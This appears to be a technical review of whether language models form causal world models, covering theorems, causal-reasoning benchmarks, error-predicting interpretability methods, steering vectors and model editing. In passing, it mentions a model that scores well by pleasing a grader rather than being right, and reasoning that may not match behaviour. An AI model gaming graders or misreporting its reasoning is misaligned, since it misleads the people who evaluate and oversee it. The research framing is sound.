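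The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random, and neither assumption fits language models. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both. For agents that choose at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens, the new result requires the failure rate δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also notes that an agent may not need the true transition probabilities if its goals concern only what it observes. A language model whose reward depends on how its answer looks to a grader could therefore do well without learning whether the answer is true.

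The theorems also assume that someone tells the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that the theorem still applies to an agent that succeeds without this information, because the agent could ignore the information and succeed with it too. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must store if it has to work out the conditions from its own experience. For example, the papers in two towns may carry the same headline this morning, though one town's editor is honest and the other's prints that headline every day. A traveller who should stay at home in the first town and go to the airport in the second must have something in memory that distinguishes the towns.

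The result applies to any summary of past experience that an agent uses to choose its actions. For a language model, this summary could be the activations from which it computes its scores. But a simple label for each town would be enough to tell the towns apart. For an observer to be able to decode the effects of actions from memory, Yamin and colleagues also require the memory to predict how well each action would do on a set of goals designed to test one-step predictions.

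Even if a language model met all these conditions after further training, the guarantee would cover only the environments in which it succeeds. A model that reliably repairs programs must encode how edits affect programs, but it could do this without encoding why airlines cancel flights.

The limits on predicting behaviour apply only if the language model is grounded and acts as if it had one consistent causal model. Grounding is more plausible after training that rewards completed tasks than after pretraining alone, because the reward gives the model feedback on the effects of its decisions. Consistency is doubtful if the model's choices change with the phrasing of the prompt. Evaluators could also ask the model what it would do in new conditions, but Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because what a system says may not match what it does.

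### Objections to the theorems

The 2024 theorem shows that an observer could compute a causal model from the agent's decisions. It doesn't show that the agent has variables for storms and flights in its activations or uses them to decide, and Richens and colleagues make the same point. A giant table that listed the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, although nobody would say that it reasons about causes. A network could not store such a table, because the table would need an entry for each of infinitely many mixtures of interventions. The network would have to compute its decisions from something more compact, but the theorems don't show what that is.

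Another objection, that the argument is circular, has some truth, because doing well under every intervention already sounds like causal knowledge. However, the traveller only chooses between going and staying, and her choices still reveal how the other variables affect one another, including those she never sees. Earlier theory on adapting to new conditions assumed that the agent's knowledge took the form of causal assumptions. Richens and Everitt allow the agent to use any other kind of shortcut and still conclude that it has a causal world model.

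The objection limits the theorem's use in forecasting a language model's behaviour, because the theorem assumes the good performance that a forecaster hopes to predict. It is more useful for forecasting failures. If a model's training leaves it unable to tell which of two variables causes the other, and the difference matters for its task, it must do badly under some intervention. A network trained only on the archive cannot distinguish a storm that causes both the headline and the cancellation from a headline that causes the cancellation. Yet when the editor is bribed, the correct answer is 0.34 in the first case and 0.74 in the second.

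## The view that predicting text does not teach causes

A network trained on the storm town's archive learns to continue texts that other people wrote. During training it cannot intervene, for example by bribing the editor, and observe the result. Sceptics argue that it can therefore learn only correlations, however much text it is trained on.

### More data of the same kind

Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream mainly because it is sunny, and wearing shorts has no effect on appetite. A network trained on records of clothes and purchases, but not of the weather, might model shorts as a cause of ice cream sales. Researchers use the term causal confusion when a model is wrong about which parts of its environment cause which.

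Say that 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream on sunny days and 25% do on other days. If s is the share of people in shorts whom the records caught on a sunny day, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s)

In a sunny town where s is 0.8, this is 0.77. In a cloudy town where s is 0.2, it is 0.38. A network trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns, without information that distinguishes the towns, will predict about 0.58, which is too low for the sunny town and too high for the cloudy one. Another million records in the same proportions would only keep the estimate near 0.58. Extra records from the cloudy town would lower the estimate and make it less accurate for the sunny town. To do better, the network needs records of the weather, a label for each town, or training data with the same mix of weather as the place where people will use it.

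The problem gets worse if someone uses the network to make decisions. A shop that handed out free shorts because they correlate with ice cream sales would not sell more ice cream. Retraining on records from the promotion would correct the sales prediction for it, but the network might only have learned another correlation that fails after the next change.

But a network could also answer 0.58 if it had the causes right. A meteorologist who knew exactly how sunshine affects clothes and appetites would give the same figure if all she knew was that someone in one of the two towns was wearing shorts. Her answers would differ from those of a network that had the causes wrong only on the question about the free shorts.

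Real text also contains more clues than these records. It mentions sunscreen, beaches and place names, from which a network could infer the weather, much as Mohammadpour and Franke's tiny networks inferred a hidden common cause. A network that has to compress its training data might even find the right causal direction, because the true description can be shorter. Suppose the text covers 100 towns that differ only in how often the sun shines. A description that starts with the weather needs one number per town for the sunshine, plus four that hold everywhere (the probabilities of shorts and of ice cream, each with and without sun), for a total of 104. A description in which shorts cause sunshine needs three numbers per town (the probability of shorts, and the probabilities of sun with and without shorts), because the chance of sun given shorts depends on the local climate. With two more numbers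 for ice cream, the total is 302. For a single town, both descriptions need five numbers, so the true one is shorter only because the data cover towns with different climates.

This reply is strong, but it relies on the towns differing in only one respect and on training finding the shortest description. A network may learn the true structure and still keep the correlation, which helps whenever the weather is unclear. Sceptics add that a network without records of the weather or of interventions cannot check which hidden variable it should infer. Gregor Mendel inferred that plants inherit factors he could not see, but he did so through experiments in which he crossed pea plants.

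### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A language model also takes its own output as input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can lead to wrong inferences, even in a model that would predict other people's text perfectly.

They use a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out how the expert knew. Θ is the box with the prize, and A is the box that someone opens. If the network's input shows the expert opening box 1, the network should assign probability 1 to the prize being there, which is correct.

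Now the network plays the game itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes's rule gives

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The network now predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, and it would have done the same had it picked box 2, even though the box it picks will hold a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

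The hidden location is a confounder, because it determines both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. The network's own choice did not depend on the location, so the network should treat it as an intervention. Then P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) is still ½, and so is the chance of a prize. Once the box is open, its contents o are real evidence. The correct rule for updating on an action a of one's own is

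P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". For an expert's action, there would be a further factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. A model must leave this factor out for its own actions, so it can learn from their results but not from having chosen them.

A second game shows how large the error can become. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. An imperfect expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so the odds on machine 3 against any other machine should fall by a factor of 3. But if the model counts its own choice as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 6, so they double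 overall. The probability that machine 3 is the best then rises from 20% to 33%, when it should have fallen to 8%.

In one simulated run, a model that made this mistake played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, even though machine 1 was the best. Ortega and colleagues show three runs with each rule. Only one of the deluded runs settled on the best machine, but all three runs with the correct rule were mostly playing it by the end. These runs used exact probabilities instead of a trained network, so more training would not have helped.

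In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. The hidden variable is what the writers of the training text knew or intended. If a chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the guess enters its context looking like something an informed person wrote. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps going back to cheeseburgers however often a customer corrects it. They expect the problem to be small when the user's words reveal most of the hidden information and serious when those words are ambiguous. The problem could also build up over time if the model's successors are trained on its output.

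Whether this is an error seems to depend on what the text is for. If a network trained on the storm town's archive writes an imaginary front page that begins with the storm headline, it should give the flight report a probability of 0.74, as in real papers. If the network is meant to inform travellers about today's flights, and had no information about the weather when it wrote the headline, the right probability is 0.34.

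Feedback on a model's own actions can correct the delusion. In the training method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts, its action goes into its memory, and an expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's choice, so the model learns how to continue after its own mistakes. Recordings of experts cannot in general replace this feedback, because when the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A larger collection has the same problem, because another recording that contains the model's action may come from a case where the hidden variable had a different value.

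Developers now routinely train language models on the results of their own actions, for example by running the programs a model writes and rewarding it when they work. The online essay *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that a model has to predict the consequences of its actions, P(X | do(A)), to work well with users, and that predicting a fixed collection of text trains it for a different task. Training with rewards supplies some of the missing interventions, since a confident wrong guess now lowers the model's reward. But it covers only the kinds of action the model has tried and the results that someone measured. A model might learn from failed tests that its programs can be wrong and still present a guess about a menu as fact.

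### Causal parrots

A model trained to predict text could also answer questions about causes correctly without having a causal model, because people have written down so many of the answers. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of altitude and temperature. A scientist can work out from measurements that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, while a language model can get the same conclusion from Wikipedia.

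In a well-known correlation, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. Wealth explains both, so making every country eat more chocolate would not produce more laureates. Statistics on chocolate and laureates alone cannot establish this, but a sentence stating that wealth explains both can.

Zečević and colleagues call the source of such sentences a meta structural causal model, which is a causal model whose ordinary observations contain the answers to questions about interventions in another. Evidence from a lower rung cannot in general settle questions on a higher one when the data come without causal assumptions, but here the data contain those assumptions. The researchers conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training text and repeating it lowers the training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot".

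Zečević and colleagues concede that proving the conjecture would mean tracing the causal statements in the training text and showing that repeating them was the best way to lower the error. They consider this nearly infeasible, and they tested only whether models answered correctly. Some questions were about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, though they suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. The scores are dated, but they illustrate a weakness of the conjecture. If a wrong answer means that the model never learned the fact and a right answer means that it had read the fact, no score could count against the conjecture.

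A better test would use a system that no training text describes. An experimenter could invent a machine with meaningless part names, give the results of a few experiments on it in the prompt, and ask about an intervention not among them. They could then reverse one causal link while changing as few words as possible, or delete a result that the answer depends on. If a model works out the consequences from the prompt, its answer should change when the link is reversed, and it should do no better than guessing when the result is deleted. If it repeats what usually follows similar wording, its answers should stay much the same in all three versions.

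A model could pass this test by copying a method instead of a fact. Zečević and colleagues raise this possibility for prompts that contain worked examples, where they see no way to tell understanding from imitation of the steps. The difference matters for predicting behaviour on new inputs, because a copied method that works on new systems, unlike a copied fact, can produce answers that nobody has written down. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network produced such answers to counterfactual questions about systems for which it had seen none, which counts against a strict version of the conjecture.

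### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

People can learn a good deal of science from books without ever running a controlled trial. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether a network could similarly learn to be a scientist by studying records of experiments and then running its own. Like Butkus and Kriegeskorte, they point out that text can record the results of interventions.

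The simplest test by Lampinen and colleagues had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every round. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as far as possible. A network learned only to imitate recordings of the expert's actions. In these recordings, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in rounds where D was the strongest influence on E. To do well, it had to discover and use a link it had never seen.

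The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each round. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training. The network had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables change was not enough.

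Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The player was not told which property mattered, but could first change an object and see whether it earned the reward. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had chosen the examples that worked best for the two familiar properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than how it would usually perform.

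Explanations can also settle questions that correlations leave open. In another experiment, the object that earned the reward was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could have explained the reward. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the properties, these networks chose by shape. This matters for the sceptics' first argument because text about shorts and ice cream often includes the reason people buy ice cream.

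These results are compatible with the finding by Ortega and colleagues that recordings of experts are not enough. In the game with the boxes, the expert acts on information that the recordings leave out, whereas in the game with five variables, the expert starts out knowing no more than the network, and the recordings include everything it discovers before it acts. Web text contains both kinds of record. A programmer's log of tracking down a bug gives most of the reasons for each step, while a doctor may recommend a treatment in their notes without mentioning that the patient looked frail. A passively trained network should learn better strategies from the log than from the notes.

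The worlds in these experiments had few variables and few possible actions. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that are also trained on their own actions to develop more reliable strategies.

### Tests of causal reasoning

If language models relied on correlations and remembered facts, they should fail when a text contradicts these, and in 2024 they often did. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, which events in a story caused which. It did well when the story told events in causal order but much worse when the effects came first, as in a story that began with a successful fundraiser and then explained that a wine tasting had made it possible. It often took the event mentioned earlier for the cause.

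Remembered facts also led to errors. In stories assembled from real sentences, GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly when the causal link matched its prior knowledge, but 52% when the link was unusual, such as erosion of a stream bank leading to higher prices. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the unusual links only to 58%. When the researchers had GPT-4o write out the story's whole causal graph and answer from the graph, accuracy on those links rose to 93%. So GPT-4o could find the right structure in the text but did not use it when asked a direct question. In a related test, where the stories told effects before causes, the graph no longer helped when GPT-4o answered from both the graph and the story.

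Newer models do far better on some tests. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, regularly exceed 90% on CLadder, a widely used test that covers all three rungs. A program generates the test's questions from templates, and each question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined these scores by deleting information needed for a correct calculation.

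- Without the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.
- Without some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models were still 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.
- A random forest, a simple statistical method that knows nothing about causes, reached 87% after training on surface features of the questions.

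For many of the questions, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease nearly always gives the right answer. This shortcut would fail in the storm town, where flight reports are far more common on days with the headline, but forcing the headline has no effect on them.

The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely picked up CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. This is plausible, but deleting the graphs from the questions does not prove it, because a model might fill in a missing graph from general knowledge if the subject is familiar, as a person would. The results show that a model can score highly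 on CLadder without using the graph provided, but not that it is unable to use one.

The models did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, where they scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. A general ability to reason about causes should have helped on both tests. But the random forest trained on CLadder reached 79.1% on CounterBench, so surface patterns were available there too and the models did not use them. *METER* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a third test, in which models trained to reason lost less accuracy than other models as questions moved from finding causes to interventions and counterfactuals. People correctly answered 95.8% of the questions about finding causes, 92.8% of those about interventions and 91.0% of those about counterfactuals, so they also found the last two kinds slightly harder.

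*Better Think Thrice* (2026) instead checks whether a model's answers stay consistent with one another under hypothetical interventions. This could expose a model that repeats unconnected facts. But a model that wrongly treats headlines as a cause of flight cancellations could still give consistent answers.

Most what-if questions that people ask have no single correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. They had GPT-5.4 break each model's answers into graphs of causes and effects, then score how well each answer supported its links and how fully it covered the mechanisms and consequences that matter. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. For every model, the most common fault in weak answers was a causal gap,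 where the answer stated a consequence without explaining how it would come about. About 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers departed from the imagined premise, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models.

The scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges, though less well than the judges agreed with one another. But the causal part of the score measures only whether the answer makes each link explicit, not whether the link is true, so a clear chain of false causes could outscore a sound answer that skipped an obvious step.

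## Whether causal variables found inside a model predict its answers on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who know which causal variables a network uses on familiar inputs can check whether it still uses them on an unfamiliar one, which may help them judge whether to trust its answer. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. Two were the price-range task and a version of the gift task. The other three were naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects (MMLU), and answering as if unfamiliar with the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage came from.

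For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and located its variables in the activations, mostly by distributed alignment search. They then changed each task's prompts in two ways. In the price questions, for example, they used a different currency sign or added typing errors, and in the gift task they replaced American names with Chinese ones or rephrased the template. They chose changes that made the model less accurate but left the rule for the correct answer the same. The changes are mostly new wordings of a familiar task, and none of them alters the task's causal structure.

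### Two ways to check a variable

In the gift task, the variable is whether the correct answer is the first or second name in the sentence. Suppose a test sentence mentions Li Bai and Du Fu, Du Fu gives someone a book, and the network outputs "Li Bai". The first method, counterfactual simulation, estimates whether this output is right without access to the correct answer.

1. Read the variable's value off the network's answer. "Li Bai" is the first name, so the value should be "first".
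2. Take a verified sentence, which is one the network answered correctly before the shift. Say that it mentions Mary and John, that Mary gives someone a ball, and that the answer is John, the second name.
3. Run the network on the verified sentence, but replace the part of its activations that stands for the position with the same part from the test run.
4. Check whether the answer changes to Mary, the first name.
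5. Repeat this with other verified sentences. The score is the share of answers that follow the transplanted value, or their average probability.

This is an interchange intervention with the test input as the source. A high score means the test run produced the variable in a form the rest of the mechanism can use. A low score suggests the network reached its answer in some other way, and Huang and colleagues expect such answers to be wrong more often.

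That expectation could fail if the network clearly stored "second" but still answered "Du Fu", because the transplant would work just as well and the wrong answer would get a high score. Alpaca seemed to use its usual mechanism on many of the price questions it got wrong. Counterfactual simulation can therefore detect errors only when the variable is garbled or the network bypasses it.

The second method, value probing, measures how clearly the variable takes one of its known values. It trains a linear classifier on the verified inputs to distinguish "first" from "second", using only the part of the activations that represents the variable. On a test input, the score is the classifier's probability for the more likely value. A score near 0.5 means the activations lie between the two values. This method takes less compute than the first because it needs no transplants, but it doesn't test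 whether later layers respond to the variable.

### Right and wrong answers after a shift

Huang and colleagues compared methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

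Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC on eight of the ten shifts and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The table shows some of the results. Output confidence is the probability the network gives to its own answer, measured using whichever version of this method worked best. The ordinary probe predicts correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt, without using information about their causal role.

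| Shift | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Gift: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam: a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On price questions with the familiar dollar sign, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Many activations correlated with correctness on familiar inputs, but few still did after the shift, and these were largely the ones that had a causal effect on the answer. This is the study's best evidence that causal role matters for generalisation, because a researcher who had looked only at familiar inputs would have wrongly chosen the ordinary probe.

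In the city task, the model's accuracy on new cities fell as the shift grew, from 89% with two example cities from Vietnam in the prompt to 72% with two from Suriname. The AUC of output confidence also fell, from 0.93 to 0.74, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

These methods predict whether an answer is right, but they don't predict which wrong answer the model will give. If the model is wrong about which country a city is in, its answer could be any other country. The methods also require running the model on the new input first, so they can help someone decide which answers to check, but they can't predict a failure on an input that nobody has tried.

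Even for checking answers, an AUC of 0.86 is less useful when errors are rare. The model was right on 91% of the prompts with the new currency sign. If a cut-off caught three quarters of its wrong answers and also flagged a quarter of its right ones, only 23% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

### Variables that control answers but do not predict errors

On familiar exam questions, output confidence had an AUC of 0.81, slightly better than value probing (0.80) and counterfactual simulation (0.79). The high-level model for this task has only one intermediate variable, the position of the chosen option, and leaves out how the network works out an answer in algebra or law. An error in the network's legal reasoning can still lead to a clear choice of option B, and the variable then looks the same as if B were correct.

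Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of correctness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. Suppose a network always represents the price correctly but sometimes compares it wrongly with the bounds. Transplanting the price representation could change the answer exactly as the high-level model predicts, giving an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But the price would be represented equally clearly for right and wrong answers, so its AUC would be 0.5. To predict errors, a variable has to influence the answer and also be represented less clearly when the network makes a mistake.

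Late layers can have a similar problem. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied two models that wrote programs in Python, C++ and Java and then judged, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. They used both methods to predict which of these verdicts were right. The table gives the average AUC on programs in the language used to fit the predictors and on programs in another language.

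| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods lost less accuracy than the ordinary probe, as Huang and colleagues would expect. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. Both also failed on Qwen3-Coder when Campos and colleagues fitted them on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, with AUCs of 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.55 for output confidence. Where the causal methods helped, they mostly identified problems on which the model judged programs unreliably. They were no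 better than the probe at identifying which of several programs for the same problem the model had misjudged.

The choice of directions mattered for Qwen3-Coder. Value probing with randomly chosen directions had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for directions found by distributed alignment search. But in some later layers of gpt-oss, transplants changed the verdict as intended in 91–95% of cases, while value probing had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58. In two earlier layers, transplants worked only 54–64% of the time, but value probing had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.68. Perhaps the later layers contain little besides the finished verdict, which may be just as clear when it is wrong. Yet late layers in Qwen3-Coder had equally high interchange intervention accuracy and did predict errors. High interchange intervention accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a variable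 will predict errors, so researchers have to test that separately.

### Circuits in new formats

A less demanding approach does without the high-level model and tests only whether a network uses the same components on new inputs. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models with problems such as 44 + 22, written in digits or in words. The median model solved 87% of the problems in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

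They paired each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus. They then estimated how much each unit of the network contributed to the difference between its two answers, using a fast approximation to transplanting the units one by one. The numeric circuit consisted of the 1% of units that contributed most on problems written in digits. For each problem written in words, they added up these units' contributions to measure how strongly the model engaged the circuit.

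In English, 12 of the 13 models engaged the circuit significantly more on the problems they solved than on those they failed. Accuracy was close to zero when engagement was low, and higher engagement made a right answer more likely but did not ensure it. Failure was therefore easier to predict than success, as expected if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. Real transplants supported the approximation, since the circuit generally had more effect on problems the models solved.

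In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as engagement of the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish. Engagement accounted for 11% of the variation in correctness in English and 5% in Spanish, where uncertainty accounted for 20%. Engagement still added some predictive information that uncertainty and trained probes did not. A circuit located using problems in digits that the model got wrong had almost no predictive value in English, so it seems to matter that the circuit comes from successful calculations. But de Varda and colleagues had only a quarter as many wrong answers as right ones to locate it with, which could also have made it less accurate.

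Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, similarly proposes predicting how well a model generalises from how consistently it uses one circuit across the parts of a task. Other results on whether circuits carry over to unfamiliar inputs are mixed. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a circuit for finding answers in a given passage. Disabling it lowered accuracy on three other sets of questions more than disabling a random circuit did.

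*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) returns to the gift task in GPT-2 and measures faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full network. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85. A low score after a shift may therefore reflect a method that finds poor circuits for the new inputs, even when run on them, rather than a failure to generalise.

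### Steering directions

Steering is an intervention that adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a network's activations to make some behaviour more likely. Developers find the vector using one set of prompts and want it to work on others, but it often fails even when those prompts resemble the original ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues, who found the same problem and also found that the effects were consistently weaker when the prompt contained additional instructions for or against the behaviour.

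An average effect can persist when the inputs change, even as the side effects get worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built steering methods to make Gemma-2-2B bring up a chosen concept, and compared their performance on English prompts with their performance on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Their overall score combines how clearly the concept appears, how fluent the text is and whether it still answers the request. The 13 methods with a meaningful effect in English kept between 43% and 100% of their overall improvement in the other languages. Asking for the concept in the prompt, with an instruction written by another language model, kept all of it.

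One of the simplest steering vectors, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, kept 46% of its overall improvement in the new languages. The concept appeared almost exactly as often as in English, with a gain of 0.31 on a two-point scale in both cases. But the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58, and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. A test that measured only how often the concept appeared would have missed this damage.

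Whether a vector transfers also depends on the behaviour and the task. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors representing languages, taken from a task about whether one sentence follows from another, raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 73.6% to 77.0%. Vectors taken from the mathematics problems themselves raised it to 76.5%. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors for some writing styles, such as second-person narration, lost much of their effect when a model summarised or wrote emails, while the vector for a tweet-like style became more effective.

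Weak transfer can be due to the questions a steering vector is applied to rather than the vector itself. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors meant to make Gemma-3 12B acknowledge cues from the prompt in its written reasoning. Their effect depended mainly on the questions they were applied to, not the questions used to build them. On GPQA, a set of science questions, vectors from every source worked. Some of these had no effect on the questions used to build them, so testing them only on those questions would have missed their effect on GPQA.

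### Edited facts

Edits that change a fact in a network's weights can be tested similarly, because people can ask about the fact in many ways. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of nine methods. One edit, for example, changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. On one standard set of facts, the method MEMIT produced the new answer 98% of the time. When the prompt ended in "is not" instead of "is", it still produced that answer 69% of the time.

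A general difficulty with negation might explain part of this. But Liu and colleagues also edited the network with negated statements, such as that a person's mother language is not English. When asked about these facts, the edited network gave the ruled-out answer 82% of the time. This suggests that the edit mainly linked the name to the word "English" and made little use of the words between them. The problem was smaller on another set of facts, where a network edited with the same method gave the new answer to negated prompts only 6% of the time, although the edits also succeeded less often on ordinary prompts (78%).

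An edit's success rate can drop because of how success is measured, not only because the inputs shift. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama-2-7b-chat. The edits worked 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Most of the gap arose because earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, and ignored anything it added afterwards, such as a contradiction.

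A controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B isolated the effect of a new prompt by keeping the old measure and only adding task instructions to the prompt. MEMIT's success rate fell from 97% to 91%, while the rate for GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, fell from nearly 100% to 41%.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate under realistic conditions was about 10%. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) tested edits to Llama 3 8B on an unfamiliar task about changing the sentiment of its answers. As the number of edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, MEMIT's score fell from 59 to 43, and the score of AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, fell from 76 to 53. In these cases the edits changed the network while the inputs stayed the same, so a variable or direction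 that researchers located before the edits might no longer play the same role after them.

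## Changing the training data to test what causes generalisation

Researchers can learn why training produced a particular computation by changing the training data and retraining, whereas intervening on a finished network can only show what it computes. Retraining doesn't require an alignment map or any hypothesis about the activations, and researchers can compare the resulting networks on inputs quite unlike the documents they changed.

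### The effect of one document

Suppose we want to know how much one article about a storm contributed to a network's probability for a flight report. Let m(D, s) be that probability after training on the dataset D with random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. The effect of an article z is

E[m(D, s)] − E[m(D without z, s)]

where E is the average over seeds. The average matters because training twice on the same data with different seeds also gives two different networks.

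Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that comparing averages can still miss an effect. Suppose every network trained with the article gives the report a probability of 0.5, while half of those trained without it give 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average effect is zero, but the article makes the outcome of training much more predictable. Similarly, in a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions.

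If the seed is the same in both runs, we are asking what this particular network would have been like without the article, which is a third-rung question. As with the Gumbel noise, the answer depends on a convention. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted a passage from its batch of eight and left every later batch unchanged. Moving the later passages up to fill the gap would have given a different network.

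Applying the definition takes many training runs. In that experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small once on all 1,024 passages and once without each of 50 chosen passages, and repeated this for 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing every passage would have taken 51,250 runs. Training a large model thousands of times is too expensive, and the effect of one document in an enormous corpus is usually so small that distinguishing it from noise would take many seeds. Researchers therefore estimate these effects without retraining, and use small models to check the estimates.

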